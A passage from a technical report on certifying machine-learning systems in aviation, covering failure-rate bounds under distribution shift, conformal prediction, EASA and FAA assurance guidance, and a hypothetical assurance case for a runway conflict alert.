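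The calculation needs four numbers besides the tested failure rate:

- how often the untested kind occurs in service;
- how often the detector fails dangerously on it;
- what share of those failures the monitor catches, which is not the same as the share of snowy images it rejects;
- how often the fallback is safe after a rejection, which the figures above take to be always.

Each of these three rates is much easier to bound than a rate of one in 100,000. About 3,000 representative approaches without snow would show that snow affects fewer than one in 1,000, and 29 approaches in snow without a dangerous failure would show a failure rate in snow below 10%. To show that the monitor catches at least 90% of dangerous failures, a developer needs to see it catch 29 out of 29. But if only one snowy approach in ten produces a dangerous failure, collecting 29 failures takes about 290 snowy approaches.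 If snow affects one flight in 1,000, meeting that many by chance takes about 290,000 flights. Bounding the rates separately therefore saves no testing unless the test team seeks out snow or can trust simulated snow. When the three bounds are combined, 95% confidence in each guarantees only 85% confidence in all of them together.

The harder requirement is a complete list of the kinds of approach. The sum leaves out snowy approaches if no one thought to list them. A representative test of 300,000 approaches would have included about 300 snowy ones and about 30 failures, so it would have exposed the problem even if no one had thought of snow. A test collected in one season, or before the airline added northern destinations, would not have exposed it.

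### General bounds on the effect of a shift

Some mathematical bounds avoid the list of kinds. Let P be the distribution of approaches in the test and Q the distribution in service. Their *total variation distance*, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. "The detector fails dangerously" is itself an event, so

failure rate in service ≤ failure rate in test + TV(P, Q).

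In the snow example, the distance is 0.001 because the test gave snow a probability of zero. The bound is therefore 101 failures in 100,000, compared with a true rate of 11. The bound is higher because it allows for the detector failing on every snowy approach. To support a claim of one in 100,000, the distance would have to be below one in 100,000, so test and service conditions would have to be almost identical.

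A developer also cannot measure the distance between P and Q from images alone. No two camera images are identical, so two finite collections always look completely different if each image counts as its own event. An estimate therefore has to assume which differences matter. P and Q must also describe images together with their correct answers. The same runway image can have a different correct position if the recorded runway width is wrong, as it was at Vero Beach, and comparing images would not reveal this difference.

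Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, replaced total variation with a distance that depends only on what the available models can distinguish. Their result concerns models that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an aircraft will enter a runway. For every model h in a family H,

e_Q(h) ≤ e_P(h) + ½·d(P, Q) + λ.

Here e_Q(h) is the model's error in the new conditions, which the developer wants to know, and e_P(h) is its error in the old conditions, which the developer can estimate from labelled test data.

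The distance term compares how often pairs of models from the family disagree under P and under Q. The largest change in the disagreement rate over all pairs is ½·d(P, Q). Measuring disagreement does not require the correct answers, so unlabelled recordings from the new airport are enough in principle. In practice, a large family of neural networks contains pairs that agree almost everywhere at the old airport and disagree almost everywhere at the new one, which makes the term close to one and the bound useless. Restricting the family reduces the distance but may raise the errors in the other terms.

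The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error that any one model in the family can achieve on both distributions:

λ = min [e_P(h′) + e_Q(h′)], over all h′ in H.

λ is large when the two places require contradictory answers. In an extreme version of the earlier hold-line example, aircraft that slow down always stop at one airport and always cross at another, while aircraft that keep their speed do the opposite. If the same speeds are equally common at both airports, the distance term is zero for a model that sees only speed. Yet a model that is always right at the first airport is always wrong at the second, and λ is one. Unlabelled speeds from the second airport look normal. Only recordings that show which aircraft crossed could reveal the difference, so λ cannot be estimated without labelled data from the new conditions. A developer with those labels can measure the model's error there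 directly, which usually gives a tighter estimate than the bound.

Even with a favourable λ, the bound is far too coarse to establish a failure rate of one in 100,000. If two models disagree on half of all approaches, a sample of 300,000 estimates their disagreement rate only to within about 0.1 percentage points, roughly 90 times the permitted failure rate. The bound is more useful as a warning against assuming that a system is safe because new data look familiar.

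### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* puts a margin around each answer instead of bounding a model's overall failure rate. Suppose a detector marks the left edge of the runway, and on nine labelled calibration images it was off by 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 12 pixels. If a tenth image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest calibration error, so a margin of 7 pixels contains the true edge at least 80% of the time. A margin of 12 pixels raises this to 90%, but nine images are too few to guarantee a higher rate with any finite margin.

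With n calibration errors and a permitted miss rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The method works with any network and any pattern of errors. Its only condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. But a low miss rate still requires a lot of data, with at least 99,999 calibration approaches for a rate of one in 100,000.

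Zouzou and colleagues used this method for the enlarged runway boxes described earlier. They set α to 30% and divided it equally among the four sides of the box, so that each side could fall short 7.5% of the time. This split is cautious because a box that falls short on one side often falls short on others too. Measured coverage was between 73.9% and 77.1%, a little above the 70% target, so about one box in four still cut off part of the runway. The boxes grew by an average of 7 to 12 pixels per side.

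A lower α would give larger boxes and fewer cut-off runways, but the number of calibration images limits how low α can go. If all 2,315 LARD test images went into calibration, the smallest total miss rate that this four-way division could guarantee would be about one in 580. Because the images show so few runways, they also provide less independent evidence than 2,315 images of different runways would. The guarantee applies only to boxes that the detector has drawn around a runway, so it doesn't cover runways for which the detector drew no box.

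Coverage is also only an average over cases. In *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023), a landing aircraft's system predicts the region a ground vehicle may reach and warns if that region touches the runway. According to the paper, the method cannot give a confidence level for a particular input. If 90% of approaches are in clear weather and the rest are in haze, a 90% guarantee can hold even when coverage is 100% in clear weather and zero in haze.

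When conditions change, the new case is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to restore coverage if only the mix of inputs changes, and by a known amount. Each calibration case is weighted by how much more common such cases are in service than in calibration. In the example above, suppose the errors of 7 and 12 pixels came from hazy images, and the ratio of hazy to clear images is three times as high in service as in calibration. The two hazy images then get a weight of 3 each, and the seven clear ones a weight of 1 each. A new hazy image also has a weight of 3, so the total is 7 + 6 + 3 = 16. Errors up to 7 pixels account for 10/16 of the weight, or 63%, and errors up to 12 pixels for 13/16, or 81%. The margin for 80% coverage therefore grows from 7 pixels to 12.

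Reweighting the calibration images works well for a known change in how often familiar conditions occur, such as a winter schedule with more haze. It can't help with snow if no calibration image contains snow, because it has no snow images to give more weight to. The weights also have to be right, and for camera images a developer would have to estimate them with another model. If the correct answer for a given image also changes, the weights do not restore the guarantee.

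Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, instead asked how much coverage one can lose when the condition fails. Their bound is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ·dᵢ, summed over the calibration cases.

The term dᵢ is the total variation distance between the original data and the data after swapping calibration case i with the new case. The weights wᵢ are fixed in advance and add up to slightly less than one. A developer can give more weight to cases likely to resemble the new one, such as last week's approaches, but relying on fewer cases usually makes the margin less stable.

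If one service approach in 1,000 is snowy and no calibration approach is, each dᵢ is 0.001, and coverage falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. That loss hardly matters for a 90% guarantee, but it is 100 times the miss rate that a 99.999% guarantee permits. Conformal prediction is therefore a reasonable way to size a crop or to decide when a forecast is too vague to use, but its guarantee is too weak to support a claim of one failure in 100,000 when conditions change.

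### The bounds in the EASA and Daedalean reports

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, worked with Daedalean on two reports about neural networks in aviation. The first, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), examined generalisation and how a safety assessment could use guarantees from learning theory. A *generalisation bound* is an upper limit on the difference between a model's error on a sample and its error on new data from the same distribution.

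Bounds on the error rate that are calculated from training data must allow for the possibility that the network has memorised that data. Classical bounds grow with the network's capacity, measured by how many examples it could fit with arbitrary labels. A modern network can often fit more examples than its training set contains. The bound then exceeds 100%, so it can't support any claim about the error rate.

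Bounds from an untouched test set do not depend on the size of the network. A common one states that, with probability 1 − δ,

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 independent test cases and 95% confidence, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. That is small enough to compare detectors or choose settings for the software that tracks the runway between frames. Reducing the term to one in 100,000 would take 15 billion cases. The zero-failure calculation takes only 300,000 because it uses the fact that no failures occurred.

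The second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), warns that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate such guarantees. If a developer runs the zero-failure test on ten detectors with the same approaches and picks one that passes, each detector's chance of passing despite too high a failure rate must be limited to 0.5% instead of 5% to keep the overall confidence at 95%. This raises the requirement from 300,000 approaches to 530,000.

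Cima and colleagues also require inputs in operation to fit the distribution identified during development. This condition is right, and it means that the bounds do not cover the shifts considered here. They turn to runtime monitoring to reject inputs that do not fit. A safety argument then also needs the monitor's miss rate on unfamiliar approaches, which a developer can measure only by collecting data from such approaches.

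## European and US rules for approving machine learning in aviation

Testing cannot establish very low failure rates for ordinary software either, so aviation authorities also consider how engineers developed it. In *development assurance*, engineers write down what the software must do, trace each part of the code to one of these requirements, and test the software against every requirement. How rigorous this work must be depends on the software's assurance level, which is A if a failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major and D if minor.

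This method does not cover the parameter values that determine whether a runway detector finds a runway. Engineers can verify that the program running the network correctly carries out its operations, which are mainly multiplication and addition. But the millions of parameter values came from training, and no single value corresponds to a requirement. The program can carry out every multiplication as specified and still miss the runway at dusk. More detailed requirements would not solve this, because engineers would have to specify in pixels what a runway looks like in every kind of light. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, count perception in poor visibility among the problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve.

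### Describing the conditions and the data

EASA's approach is *learning assurance*, which means planned evidence that data, training and testing give a model fit for its intended use. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper lists numbered objectives for the company seeking approval. Development follows a W-shaped process that came out of the first EASA and Daedalean report, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021). Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The W joins two Vs. In the first, engineers train and test a model. In the second, they convert it into software for the aircraft's computer and test it again, because conversion can change the model's outputs, for example if that computer stores numbers less precisely. Ordinary software assurance still applies to the code.

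The applicant first describes the conditions of use, called the operational design domain (ODD). Objective DA-03 is to "define the set of parameters pertaining to the AI/ML constituent ODD", where the constituent is the model and the software and hardware immediately around it. For a camera system, these parameters include weather, position, brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The ODD can be narrower than the conditions in which the whole system operates, but the system then needs another way to handle the conditions outside the ODD. Under DA-07, specialists review the parameters' ranges and how they depend on each other. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that developers get no further guidance on how to define an ODD. Two developers could therefore set different limits for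 the same detector, as the LARD researchers did with their approach cones.

Next come the data. Under DA-04, the applicant sets requirements for their quality, and under DM-07 it verifies that the data meet them. Two of these requirements are completeness and representativeness. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the range of each parameter into bands and counting the examples in each combination. With ten bands of distance, six of sideways angle, five of descent angle, four times of day and five kinds of weather, there are

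10 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 6,000 combinations.

Dario and colleagues had 6,410 training images after filtering. If these were spread at random across the 6,000 combinations, about a third of the combinations would have no images. Each further parameter multiplies the number of combinations, and EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every background an image might have.

EASA suggests evaluating the trained model on every pair of values from different operational design domain (ODD) parameters. This is far more practical than testing every combination, because the example has only 349 pairs and each test image covers ten of them. However, it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a wet runway and a shallow approach.

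Representative data contain conditions in the same proportions as they occur in operation. Standard statistical tests can compare distributions of a single quantity, such as brightness. For whole images, EASA describes a program that estimates how likely a dataset is to come from the right distribution, and requires the program to give familiar datasets a high probability and unfamiliar ones a low one. A dataset can be representative without being complete. If one approach in 1,000 is snowy, a representative set of 5,000 approaches contains about five in snow, too few to learn much about such approaches. The developer can collect more snowy approaches and weight them by how often they occur in operation, as Durand and colleagues recommend.

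Under DM-06, the applicant divides the data into separate training, validation and test sets. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no data point from the test set to appear in the other two. Consecutive video frames count as different data points, so randomly splitting the frames of one landing across the sets would pass that check. The applicant would have to set any stricter rule, such as keeping all images of a runway in the same set, in its own data requirements, which EASA expects to be more demanding for more critical systems. EASA also says that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, but the original LARD test set is almost entirely synthetic.

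### Evidence about the trained model

Under Objective LM-04, the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", which the applicant then checks on the test set under LM-14. EASA acknowledges that bounds based on a large network's complexity are often too loose to use, and suggests using bounds from a large test set for now. As the previous section explained, such bounds assume that data met in operation resemble the test data, so meeting LM-04 does not show how the model performs after a distribution shift.

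The objectives on stability and robustness address change more directly. For LM-11, the developer varies the training process, for example by replacing some training data or changing the random starting values, and examines how much the result changes. LM-12 covers small disturbances to the input, such as sensor noise, throughout the operational design domain (ODD). LM-13 requires "verification of the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions". EASA's examples include snow, fog, inputs from outside the training distribution and inputs deliberately constructed to cause errors.

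EASA says the strength of test disturbances should represent the ODD, but it does not otherwise specify which disturbances to test or how strong to make them. The choice affects which failures a developer finds. For example, a developer who tested the LARD image-statistics monitor only with random noise would have missed its failure on frosted-glass blur. EASA also warns that if a test leads the developer to change the data or the training, the test set may no longer be valid and the developer may need a new one.

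### Monitoring inputs and outputs

Under EXP-05, the aircraft must also be able to monitor in operation "that its inputs are within the specified ODD boundaries", in both range and distribution. A monitor can check the range of each image separately, but it needs many images to check their distribution. For example, ten dim images in a row may each be within the camera's brightness range, even though such a run was rare in training. EXP-06 covers the outputs, while EXP-04 and EXP-07 require the system to estimate its confidence in each answer and check that this confidence is high enough. EXP-08 requires the designers to make sure that the system records the results of these checks.

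EASA gives three uses for recorded data: operators can check that their flights remain safe, developers can look for drift and unexpected behaviour, and investigators can reconstruct accidents. Reviewing the data can help against slow changes, but it relies on someone noticing a problem after it has begun.

None of the monitoring objectives limits how many wrong answers a monitor may accept or how many right answers it may reject. The LARD flight-geometry monitor fits the wording of EXP-05 well because it rejects images from outside the approach cone, but it was hardly better than chance at identifying the detector's errors. The applicant would have to find that problem through the safety assessment, since a monitor can meet the objective without detecting errors reliably.

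EASA restricts what it will approve because it has little operational experience with its guidance, and methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives do not yet exist. For now, it accepts airborne systems trained on labelled examples only at assurance levels C and D, and it rules out systems that continue learning in service. A camera system would normally need level B if a misleading position from it would be a hazardous failure, so EASA could not yet approve such a system under this guidance.

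### MLEAP and the search for usable methods

Applicants need methods for meeting objectives such as "complete" and "representative" data. EASA oversaw a two-year research project on such methods, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP). In *Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of the final report, EASA names the participants as Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. EASA's status paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (2026) lists the subjects as generalisation, data completeness and representativeness, and robustness.

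In Issue 2, which draws on MLEAP's interim results, EASA concludes that no single method is enough to assess whether data are complete, so applicants have to assess each case separately, with several tools and usually a lot of expert work. One tool, principal component analysis, reduces the data to the two or three directions in which they vary most, so that an engineer can plot them and look for empty areas. This can reveal thin coverage between familiar conditions. It is less useful when a condition such as snow is missing altogether, because the method calculates the directions from the data it has, and the plot might show no gap where the snow images should be.

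A second tool measures entropy, roughly how varied or complex each example is, and can reveal complex regions with too few examples. A third compares the examples in two datasets to check whether one represents the other. High similarity between training and test data is hard to interpret because it may mean either that the test set covers the right conditions or that it contains near-copies of the training images.

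EASA left several methods for generalisation and robustness open in Issue 2 until the MLEAP project finished. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* came out two months later, in May 2024. The project's interim results give applicants better ways to look for gaps in their data, but they don't provide a score above which the data are complete.

### Which texts are binding

General safety rules, including those on permitted failure rates, already apply to learned systems. The texts written specifically for machine learning in aviation are still guidance, plans or drafts.

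| Text | What it is | Latest known status | Binding in itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European law for AI in general | In force since 1 August 2024, with duties phased in | Yes, but separate aviation rules are needed to apply it in detail |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | EASA guidance | Published 6 March 2024 | No |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | Draft EASA guidance | Published 3 June 2026; comments due by 12 August | No |
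| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed European specifications | Published 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 | No |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Still unpublished in late October 2026 | No |
| FAA AI roadmap | US agency plan | Published in 2024 | No |

EASA describes Issue 2 as neither definitive nor detailed, but says the agency may refer to this guidance in the documents for a particular project. If it does, an applicant seeking approval has to meet the relevant objectives or persuade EASA that another method is as good.

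Issue 2 covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that can act under a person's full oversight (Level 2). Proposed Issue 3 extends the guidance to Level 3, where people may supervise remotely or take no part in the operation. EASA (2026) also added reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge.

EASA is working towards binding rules through Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which responds to the AI Act, the law that amended Europe's basic aviation law. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and models trained with or without labelled examples. In September 2026, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. EASA says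 the work may change regulations on crew, air traffic controllers, ground equipment and aerodromes, among others. Until the second proposal is complete, developers cannot know exactly what the rules for their kind of product will be.

The industry standard is also late. The European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write ED-324/ARP6983, a detailed process for developing aviation systems with machine learning. They held an open consultation on the draft in August and September 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027. EASA plans to use such standards to complete its guidance, so applicants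 currently have a list of objectives but no agreed methods for meeting them.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has so far handled machine learning mainly one application at a time. When existing guidance does not cover a feature of a product, the agency writes an *issue paper*, which records how the applicant can show that the product meets the rules. Daedalean reports that the FAA issued one for its neural-network system in April 2022 and that EASA issued its equivalent, a Certification Review Item. Each document applies to a single project, and the FAA does not normally publish issue papers, so other companies cannot easily learn from an earlier applicant's experience.

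In 2024, the FAA published its *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance*, which sets out how the agency intends to develop its methods but creates no new requirements. The roadmap distinguishes models that stop learning before approval from models that keep learning in service. The FAA favours introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses. AIN describes the roadmap and EASA's Issue 2 as signs that regulators and industry increasingly agree on how to fit AI into existing design assurance.

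EASA, like the FAA, settles the details project by project, so the two agencies differ less in practice than the length of EASA's guidance suggests. But a company can read EASA's objectives before it designs its data collection, when changes are still cheap. The joint standard could give companies the same advantage in the US if the FAA accepts it as a way to meet FAA rules. The committee presented the draft at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025.

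### The first traffic-detection system

Daedalean's traffic detector is the main test of both routes. It uses cameras and a neural network to find other aircraft and hazards such as birds, and it alerts the pilot but does not steer the aircraft. The aeroplane version, PilotEye, began as a joint project with the US equipment maker Avidyne, and the helicopter version is called Ailumina Vista. AOPA, a US pilots' association, describes PilotEye as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance equipment. The developers are seeking approval for the detector at level C, the highest that EASA currently accepts for this kind of learning. Daedalean says both agencies are willing to use the project as a test case (AIN, 2025).

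No public announcement of approval appears to have followed, and the expected date has moved several times. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company hoped for certification by early 2025. AIN reported that by June 2025 the project had passed two of four audits and approval was expected by the end of that year. Dubois suggested in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that a system warning of runway overruns might be certified first, followed by traffic detection, within 12 months. In October 2025, AOPA reported that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation.

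In January 2026, the defence company Destinus (2026) announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and would continue its civil work. The announcement calls Daedalean's technology "certified" but doesn't name a certificate, so it is weak evidence of an approval. EASA's September 2026 status paper, which lists the agency's recent AI work, doesn't mention a certified system.

The delays do not show that the detector is unsafe. Aerospace Testing International reported that Avidyne had warned that the system's novelty put its schedule at risk. The agencies were also developing their methods while they assessed the product. But without an approval, there are no published conditions for using the detector or duties for the company once it is in service. The recording and drift checks in EASA's guidance suggest what these might include. A first certificate would show how much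 data the regulators want and what they expect the company to do when performance changes.

### Seeking approval at an unseen airport

Suppose a developer has approval for a traffic forecaster at seven airports and wants to add New Orleans, where the Amelia model did badly without local training data. EASA calls this a *change of installation*, and gives the example of a function approved at one airport that needs approval at another. The developer can reuse its earlier network description and training requirements, but most of the other objectives apply again. It must collect, label and check data that cover the change in conditions, then reassess the monitors and the model's generalisation, stability and robustness. Good results at other held-out airports would support the application but would not replace this work.

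EASA may be too optimistic in expecting a change of installation to alter the limits of the ODD without adding new parameters. When Daedalean's landing system lost its guidance at Vero Beach, the important difference was a second runway in view, which a list of distances, angles and weather conditions would not include. A developer could find every listed parameter within its approved range and wrongly conclude that the new airport is much like the old ones.

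The wording of the ODD also determines whether the developer has to apply again. Adding New Orleans is plainly a change if the approval names seven other airports, but an approval for any towered US airport already includes it, and the original test set then has to provide the evidence. Objective DM-08 includes checking that the test set covers the whole ODD, so EASA could question a broad description backed by only a few airports, though the objective sets no minimum number.

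The guidance also sets no acceptable error level for either model at New Orleans, where the seven-airport model's error was about double that of the airport's own model. The applicant defines the acceptable levels and links them to the safety assessment. The guidance sets no maximum difference in performance between familiar and new airports, and no limit on the share of errors that a monitor may miss. For equipment on an aircraft, the general safety rules do give failure rates per flight hour, but the developer has to work out how errors in metres lead to those failures.

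Regulators have good reasons to leave these levels open. A 50-metre error may be harmless in a forecast of departure delays but dangerous in a warning about a runway crossing. EASA says acceptable levels generally depend on the use, and its 2026 status paper calls for evidence proportionate to the risk. To set a fixed threshold, regulators would also have to fix how performance is measured. A detector's score depends on how much overlap counts as a match, and a forecasting system could meet a limit on average error more easily if its test included more parked aircraft. Regulators also have so little experience of approved systems that they could easily choose a number that is too strict for one product and too lenient for another.

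Without a pass mark, applicants may not learn what is acceptable until after they have collected their data, and two teams of assessors could reach different decisions on similar evidence. Even without setting one, regulators could reduce this uncertainty by specifying how applicants must report their results, for example separately for each held-out airport and for safety-critical traffic.

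## A runway conflict alert: an assurance argument, premise by premise

If the regulator sets no pass mark, the applicant has to argue that the system's level of error is acceptable. It usually does this with an *assurance case*, also called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into a claim that can be true or false, evidence such as test results, and an argument that connects the two. The case below is hypothetical.

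This example uses a hypothetical airport with a control tower and 1,000 take-offs and landings a day. A learned predictor receives the position of every tracked aircraft and vehicle once a second and forecasts the paths each could take over the next 30 seconds, with a probability for each path. A conventional program compares these paths and alerts the tower controller if another aircraft or a vehicle is likely to be on a runway while an aircraft is landing or taking off there. Pilots and drivers need the same clearances as before, and the airport's existing fixed-rule conflict alert keeps running.

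The top claim is that adding the predictor does not increase the risk of a runway collision. This is a modest claim, since a predictor that never raised an alert would satisfy it, and the developer would need separate evidence that the predictor is worth having. The claim depends on seven premises:

1. A wrong or missing alert has limited consequences.
2. The developer has stated the operational design domain (ODD), and the airport can check it.
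3. The test data represent that domain.
4. The predictor's error inside the domain has a known upper limit.
5. The system detects departures from the domain.
6. The fallback is safe and independent of the predictor.
7. The airport finds changes in service and acts on them.

### What a wrong or missing alert can do

If the predictor misses a conflict, the controller still has the existing alert and the view from the tower. If it raises a false alert, the controller can dismiss it after looking at the runway, or tell a landing aircraft to go around (climb away and try again). Pilots train for this, and it delays the landing by a few minutes. The developer could support the first premise with simulator trials that compare how soon controllers notice conflicts in the same traffic with and without the predictor.

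An alert changes how people work. Controllers may look at the runway less often because the predictor is silent, or dismiss a real alert because the last fifty were false. A false alert during take-off can also do direct harm, because an aircraft that brakes hard at high speed may run off the end of the runway.

The developer can remove most of the take-off danger by keeping the alert silent once a departing aircraft is moving too fast to stop safely, but the system will then miss conflicts in those seconds. It is harder to prevent controllers from treating silence as permission. The tower can forbid this, but habits form over months and a simulator trial lasts days. The trials can therefore support this premise for the first day of service, but not for a year later.

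### 365 false alerts for one real conflict

Suppose the predictor raises a false alert on one movement in 1,000, and the airport has one real conflict a year. The number of false alerts a year is

1,000 × 365 × 0.001 = 365.

Even if the predictor catches the real conflict, only one alert in 366 points to a real conflict, so a controller who ignored every alert would be right 99.7% of the time.

One false alert per 1,000 movements is already a demanding limit for a model that makes a new forecast every second. If each aircraft spends ten minutes on the ground, 1,000 movements a day produce 600,000 forecasts, of which only one can cause a false alert. A model that wrongly predicted a conflict in one of every 10,000 forecasts would do so 60 times a day, though some of these errors would be consecutive and count as one alert.

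A correct alert did not prevent the collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024, when a Japan Airlines A350 landed on a runway where a Coast Guard aircraft had stopped. The airport's conventional conflict warning had appeared seven seconds after the Coast Guard aircraft crossed the holding point, according to FlightGlobal. The Japan Transport Safety Board (2024) found that the warning stayed on the tower's screens for 68 seconds, but none of the three controllers whose accounts appear in its report recalled seeing it. They had little trust in the system because it sometimes gave warnings when there was no conflict, partly due to safety margins in its position calculations. It also gave warnings during normal, safe operations.

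We can't tell from Haneda how much of this was due to needless warnings. The system made no sound, and the tower had no procedure for responding to it and no formal training on it, so controllers might have missed even a reliable warning. A developer can fix all three problems, but an audible alarm that is false 365 times for every real conflict may annoy controllers more than a silent display.

The better reply is to lower the false-alert rate. The predictor could raise at most nine false alerts a year, or about one per 40,000 movements, if one alert in ten is to be real. Eggert, Howes and colleagues describe a precedent: runway status lights, which turn red when a runway is unsafe to enter or take off from. The designers required that pilots almost never see red when it was safe to proceed, even with imperfect surveillance data, and an operational evaluation at Dallas/Fort Worth showed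 that this was feasible. Those lights use hand-written rules and mostly respond to movements already under way, so a 30-second forecast is harder.

The developer could also have the system raise an alert only when several forecasts in a row predict the same conflict, but this would delay the alert. In March 2026, a regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway, and both pilots died. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the truck had entered the runway less than 20 seconds before the impact. Waiting for three more forecasts would have taken at least 15% of that time.

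Suppressing alerts about anything cleared to cross would remove many needless alerts, but it could also remove necessary ones. At LaGuardia, the controller had cleared the truck to cross and then told it several times to stop, according to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*. With this rule, the system would have given no alert. Existing practice carries a similar risk. FAA's *Section 7. Safety Logic Systems Operations Supervisor/CIC Procedures* allows a tower's manager to exclude a real aircraft or vehicle from the alert's calculations if it is likely to cause nuisance alerts. This makes the remaining alerts more believable but leaves the excluded object unprotected.

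### Stating the conditions and collecting the data

The predictor's ODD might list runway configurations, the number of moving aircraft and vehicles, open and closed taxiways, and the quality of the surveillance data. Each item needs a limit that a program or a person can check during operation.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) linked such a list to data for a camera system that reads airport signs. The list required images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, and set ranges for the camera's distance, height and sideways offset. The researchers tagged each image with the requirements it met, and a program counted the images for each tag. In one published count of 552 images, 228 showed fair weather and 48 showed snow. The four weather counts add up to 480, so 72 images apparently had no weather tag, which would be hard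 to notice without the count.

Counting can show that data match a list of conditions, but it cannot reveal a condition that nobody listed. At LaGuardia, the fire truck was one of seven emergency vehicles without a transponder, a device that broadcasts a vehicle's identity and position. The vehicles were moving close together, and the airport's surveillance system, ASDE-X, raised no alert because it could not form a high-confidence track of them, as AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026) explains. A developer whose list covered only runway layout, weather and traffic could have found every value within its limits.

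The developer can reply by studying accidents and near misses at other airports and adding each contributing condition to the ODD. For this predictor, the ODD would then require a transponder on every vehicle. The predictor cannot check this from transponder data, because a vehicle without a transponder does not appear in them. The airport would have to keep an equipment list for its own vehicles and escort visiting ones.

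For the third premise, a year of recorded traffic from the same airport would represent ordinary movements well if it included every runway configuration, but it would contain only about one real conflict. Developers can simulate more conflicts, just as the sign study took all its images from flight simulators, but a simulated conflict reflects only the mistakes its designer thought of.

Testers can create more realistic conflicts by taking a real crossing and a real landing that happened a few minutes apart and shifting one in time so that they coincide. Such a test leaves out how people react when they notice the danger, for example by braking or speeding up, so it suits warnings given 20 seconds ahead better than warnings in the last few seconds.

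### Limits on error inside the design domain

The fourth premise needs limits on the number of false alerts per movement and on the share of real conflicts that the predictor misses. Average position error is not a substitute for either measure. The developer can measure false alerts fairly quickly by running the predictor in shadow mode. This airport has 120,000 movements in four months, and by the calculation used earlier for runway detectors, that many without a false alert would show a rate below one in 40,000.

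Missed conflicts take far longer to measure. As with the runway monitor, the system would have to catch 29 conflicts out of 29 to support a catch rate of 90%, which would take 29 years at one conflict a year. Pooling a year of data from 29 airports would provide enough cases, but the Amelia results show how much errors can differ between airports.

This imbalance matters less because the top claim is only that the predictor adds no risk. False alerts are a new hazard, whereas a missed conflict leaves the controller roughly where they would have been without the predictor. The false-alert rate, which the developer can measure in months, is therefore more important for this claim. It would not be enough to support a claim that the predictor prevents collisions.

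A developer might hope for proof instead of statistics, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing it for a different function, advising pilots on how to avoid other aircraft in flight. Experimental versions of this advice are large tables that list the correct advice for each combination of a few quantities, such as distance, bearing and relative heading. The researchers trained small networks to reproduce the tables, ran them on every combination, and stored the combinations that the networks got wrong in a separate lookup table. A program consults the lookup table first and uses a network's answer only if it finds no entry.

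The combined system, called a *safety net*, matches the original tables at every listed combination even if the networks are poor, though poorer networks make the lookup table bigger. The networks alone were right on 99.65% of combinations in the system that advises turns and 97.77% in the one that advises climbs and descents. The combined systems use 4.8 and 223 mebibytes of memory, compared with at least 4,096 for a table-based version.

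The guarantee applies only to the listed combinations. The system for turns has 41 values for bearing, about 9° apart if they are evenly spaced, and the program rounds a real bearing to the nearest one. Christensen and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the guarantee to the values in between. Their tables are also simplified. In the system for turns, both aircraft fly at one fixed speed.

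The method needs a complete table of correct answers, which doesn't exist for airport traffic. A predictor that receives ten seconds of positions for five aircraft has 100 input numbers. Even if each could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and nobody could say where the aircraft would go next in each of them. Engineers can still exhaustively check the conventional program that turns forecasts into alerts. It needs only a few quantities, such as when each aircraft will reach and leave the runway, so they can compare its output with the specification for every combination on a fine grid. Statistical evidence is then needed only for the forecasts.

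### Detecting unfamiliar situations

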